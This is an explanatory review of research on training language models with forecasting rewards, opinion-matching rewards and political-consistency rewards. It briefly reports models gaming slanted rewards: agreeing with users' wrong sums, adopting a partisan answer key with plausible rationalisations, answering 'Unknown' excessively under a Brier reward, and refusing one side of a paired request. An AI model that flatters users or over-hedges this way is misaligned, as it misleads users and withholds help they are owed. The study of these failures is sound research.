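Forecasts can be checked once events resolve, so they can be used to reward a model in training as well as to test it. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use the outcomes of events as training labels. The model states a probability using only information from before a certain date, and is later rewarded according to a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which favours honest estimates.

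Developers can train a model to forecast events that have already happened, as long as they happened after the date the model's knowledge stops. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this approach to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 training questions. A typical question from their method is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. One language model wrote the questions, and another discarded unclear ones and removed hints about the answers. When the researchers left the hints in, training made the forecasts worse.

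Forecasts are especially useful for political topics because later events determine the correct answers, so the political outlook of the people who write the answer key matters less. A Republican and a Democrat who disagree about the economy can usually agree afterwards on what unemployment rate the government published. The choice of questions or the news articles that the model reads can still introduce a slant.

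Unlike a mathematics reward, a forecasting reward also penalises partisan error, but only weakly. If a model gives one party's candidates a 60% chance in races where their true chance is 50%, its average Brier penalty is 0.26 instead of 0.25. Chance variation in who wins can easily hide a difference of 0.01 per race.

### Why noisy outcomes are a problem

A single outcome often rewards the wrong forecast. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing, a forecast of 80% scores better than an honest 60% whenever the bill passes. The honest forecast has the lower average penalty (0.24 against 0.28), but that advantage would reach two standard errors only after about 96 independent bills of this kind.

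Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of such noise using school arithmetic. Levy selected problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One copy of a small Qwen model was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. Others were rewarded for getting close to the result of a weighted coin flip, so a problem whose answer was 30 had a target of 100 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. Another copy was rewarded only for using the right format. The copy trained on true answers solved about 75% of the problems. The coin-flip copies averaged about 65% and usually did worse than the format-only copy, which solved about 67.5%.

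Levy's models also failed to learn from the outcomes of real events. They ended up answering 50% to every question, which is uninformative and gives a Brier score of 0.25. Training worked better with prices from Polymarket, a betting site where a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. After this training, small Qwen models' forecasts were closer to the market's prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model without the training, but this comparison doesn't measure how accurately they predicted events.

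In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the outcome-based results are weaker than they seemed because the experiments used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec had shown that this division distorts probabilities, so noise may not be the only reason the training failed.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, describes the choice between training on outcomes and training on market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. A price is much less noisy than a single outcome, but it includes the bettors' shared mistakes. If bettors overrate one party's chances, a model trained on their prices will learn to overrate them too.

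In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during an American football game. Rewarding the model according to the game's actual result failed, partly because the updates corrupted its written reasoning. They then used a less noisy target, the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position, and kept the updates away from the reasoning. The model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

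A simple statistical table achieved the same Brier score as this model, so the result is little evidence that reasoning helped. The method also needs many similar past cases. Football provides thousands, but few past elections are much like the next one, and comparable wars are even rarer.

### Results on real events

Training on outcomes can work at a larger scale. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 yes-or-no questions, most of them synthetic, and reached a Brier score of 0.190 by combining seven trained models. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained models on live events for eight consecutive days and reports better forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions.

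In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of where such gains come from. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. At several dates before each event resolved, the model searched an archive of the news available by then, read articles and gave its probabilities. They tested it on events from March to May 2026. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the 0.190 above.

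| Model | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained with Chandak and colleagues' method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
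| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo, the untrained model picked the right outcome far more often than chance, but its Brier score was only slightly better than if it had given every outcome equal probability. This was evidently because the probabilities it stated were poor. AlphaBet improved both measures, but its forecasts were still worse than the human crowd's.

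Ye and colleagues gave several models the same sets of articles to separate the effect of better research from that of better judgment. With the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original model's. Using the articles that the trained model had found improved each model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. A gain of 0.035 remained when the models were given no articles.

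Ye and colleagues also extend Bereket and Leskovec's analysis of GRPO to events with more than two outcomes. With the division left in, training aims at a distorted probability for each outcome *k*:

distorted probability of *k* ∝ true probability of *k* ÷ spread of the rewards when *k* happens

Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the rewards have a spread of 0.1 if the first wins and 0.2 if either of the others does. Dividing each chance by its spread gives 5, 1.5 and 1, so the model learns to forecast 67%, 20% and 13%. Other spreads could flatten the forecast instead. In the experiments, the distortion made the model overconfident and worsened its Brier score but hardly changed its accuracy.

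### From forecasts to other disputed claims

Chandak and colleagues tested whether better calibration carries over to questions that aren't forecasts. Their trained version of Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on SimpleQA's factual questions, on graduate-level science and on a broad set of exam questions. This is more encouraging than Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which ordinary RLVR on mathematics worsened the same base model's calibration on general questions.

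The gains in calibration may come more from the scoring rule than from the forecasting. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training also improved calibration on general questions when the reward included a Brier term. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded forecasts for accuracy alone, the model scored worse on their combined measure of accuracy and calibration than it would have by always stating zero confidence.

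A Brier-based reward can discourage a model from guessing on hard questions. When Chandak and colleagues first tried the same reward as RLCR, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost no confidence. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated at 10% confidence, scores only 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". When they added a separate point for a correct answer, the guess's average rose to 0.11 and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. This change has a drawback for political facts, since a user may prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is probably wrong.

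Nobody seems to have tested whether forecast training improves calibration on contested political claims that aren't forecasts. Some of these claims are easy to turn into forecasts. For example, the claim that violent crime is falling can become a forecast that the FBI's next annual count will show a fall. Claims about causes are harder to convert. After a rise in the minimum wage, the government publishes employment figures, but nobody observes what employment would have been without the rise.

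Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's forecasts were consistent with each other. Training reduced most kinds of inconsistency, but inconsistency between a claim and its negation grew by 46% on one measure and 37% on another. Damani and colleagues saw a similar problem in models trained with RLCR. Because of this inconsistency, two users on opposite sides of a political claim could each ask about the version they believe and both get an encouraging answer.

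### Training a model to hold someone's opinions

The same algorithm, GRPO, can train a model to reproduce the political opinions of a person or party. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. Each copy wrote out some reasoning, then answered a policy question. It earned a reward for giving the same answer as its candidate, party or voter, and smaller rewards for format and length. The prompt didn't identify whose views to match, so the copy could learn them only from which answers earned the reward.

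Most copies first went through SFT. For the Swiss and American data, SFT used artificial arguments for and against each policy. The table shows how well the copies matched unseen answers after SFT alone and after SFT followed by GRPO. Matches are scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights rare and common answers equally.

| Model | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
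|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 66.9 | 49.0 → 52.5 | 42.8 → 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 49.4 | 35.1 → 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B | 67.6 → 70.7 | 51.9 → 53.2 | 39.2 → 45.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved the fit in eight of the nine cases, usually by a few points. Qwen3 had reasoning training before the experiment and Llama did not, yet Llama ended up with the better fit on all three datasets, so the earlier training evidently wasn't much of an advantage here.

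In one example, the reward reversed Llama's answer, though the model appealed to opportunity both times. Before training, it disagreed that unequal chances in life aren't a big problem, arguing that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on a right-leaning American's answers, it agreed, arguing that some inequality is needed to encourage hard work and that what matters is access to basic necessities and opportunities.

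The method matched left-wing people better than right-wing or centrist ones, especially among the Swiss candidates. To find out why, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss answer and trained new copies of Llama. Right-wing candidates became easier to match and left-wing ones harder, which suggests that the model's original lean mattered. But even with their answers reversed, right-wing candidates were harder to match than left-wing candidates had been originally, so the lean doesn't fully explain the gap. With only six candidates in each group and 12 test questions per candidate, the remaining difference could also be due to chance.

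The copies of right-wing Swiss candidates came out more left-wing than the candidates themselves, while those of left-wing and centrist candidates came out more right-wing. SFT on only progressive arguments made the match with right-wing candidates much worse, and SFT on only conservative arguments similarly worsened the match with left-wing candidates.

In this experiment, an answer counts as correct if it matches what this person answered. Using someone's answers as the key is legitimate when the aim is to represent their opinions. But if a developer used a partisan's beliefs about crime as the key, the model would learn those beliefs and write plausible reasons for them. Reinforcement learning updates the model in the same way whether the key comes from the FBI, a Green candidate or a campaign office, and whether or not the key is true. It is useful in mathematics because the answer key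 there is true.

### Training for balance

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward a model for treating the two sides alike. They give models matching requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and gun rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused to write the same kind of attack on Islam, offering criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

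The two scores are sentiment consistency, which measures whether the tone and framing of the paired answers match, and helpfulness consistency, which measures whether the answers give substantial help. A model that hedges every answer does well only on sentiment consistency, while a model that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks does well only on helpfulness consistency.

The training used GRPO on Qwen3-14B, with roughly 500 prompts for each goal. For tone, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then placed Qwen's answer on a scale between them. Answers at the midpoint received the highest reward. The reward was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a bland refusal received nothing. GPT-5.5 graded the final test.

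| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

After training, this fairly small model beat every leading model in the comparison on both measures. In a different test, where the model chose between outcomes for different groups of people, training also brought its choices closer to valuing lives equally across races, religions and political orientations. So a small amount of training aimed at political balance can change political answers a great deal, whereas Olmo 3's final stage of training, mostly on mathematics and code, left the pattern of its opinions largely unchanged.

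Phan and colleagues report that the training preserved the model's overall helpfulness. But neither consistency score measures whether an answer is true, so factual accuracy could have fallen even as the scores improved. The helpfulness reward could also harm calibration, because it penalises hedging. The penalty is reasonable when a model dodges a question it could answer, but where the evidence is weak, it could train the model to leave out a caveat that the reader needs.

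Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get balanced answers from a model trained on slanted data. They created 3,240 pairs of political prompts, with answers written from a strongly or moderately progressive or conservative viewpoint, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They trained one version with labels describing each answer's viewpoint, another with shuffled labels and a third with no labels. In the final test, they asked for "UNBIASED" answers, a label they had not used in training.

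The version trained with correct labels scored 64.8% for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts, compared with 49.4% with shuffled labels and 49.8% with no labels. It also refused less often and hedged more evenly between the two sides. But the original Llama, with no extra training, scored 82.0%. Correct labels therefore reversed only part of the loss caused by slanted data, and a developer would have had a more even-handed model without this training. One Claude model wrote the training answers and another graded the results, which may have inflated the gain.

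Harris and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the political answers, but they did measure accuracy in a separate arithmetic experiment. They trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning with a reward that partly encouraged it to agree with users' wrong sums, and used labels describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels and 51.5% without. The benefit was unreliable, since in three of the nine training runs with correct labels the model still tended to agree with users. The experiment does show that correcting a slanted reward needn't reduce accuracy when there is a clear right answer.

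### When the evidence favours one side

Equal treatment of two sides is a poor goal when one of them is wrong. Suppose the evidence gives a 95% chance that crime fell last year. A model that gives 50% as a compromise between the parties would sound fair but be badly calibrated, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for answering 95%. A reward for answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one could encourage such compromises if the judge treats a plain statement of fact as taking a side.

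Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency and say that a strong stance isn't necessarily biased. On this view, a model should apply the same standards to both sides, even if the verdicts differ. If 30 of one party's last 100 factual claims were false and 10 of the other's last 100 were, an even-handed fact-checker would correct the first party three times as often. The fact-checker would be biased if they demanded stronger evidence from one party or added caveats only to facts that favor that party.

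This is a good answer in principle, but the training only partly follows it. The pairs match subjects by political role, and the evidence about them may not be equally strong. If the case against one policy is better supported than the case against its counterpart, an accurate model should criticise the first more firmly, but the judge may count the difference as bias.

For factual claims, researchers could instead match pairs by strength of evidence. They could pair a well-supported claim that suits Democrats with an equally well-supported one that suits Republicans, and do the same for weak and false claims. A model should then give similar probabilities and caveats within each pair, but very different ones for true and false claims. Researchers could reward the probabilities with a proper scoring rule and use a consistency judge only for the wording. Requests for an essay on abortion or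 gun rights would still need the existing kind of pairing, because evidence can't settle which values the essay should favour.
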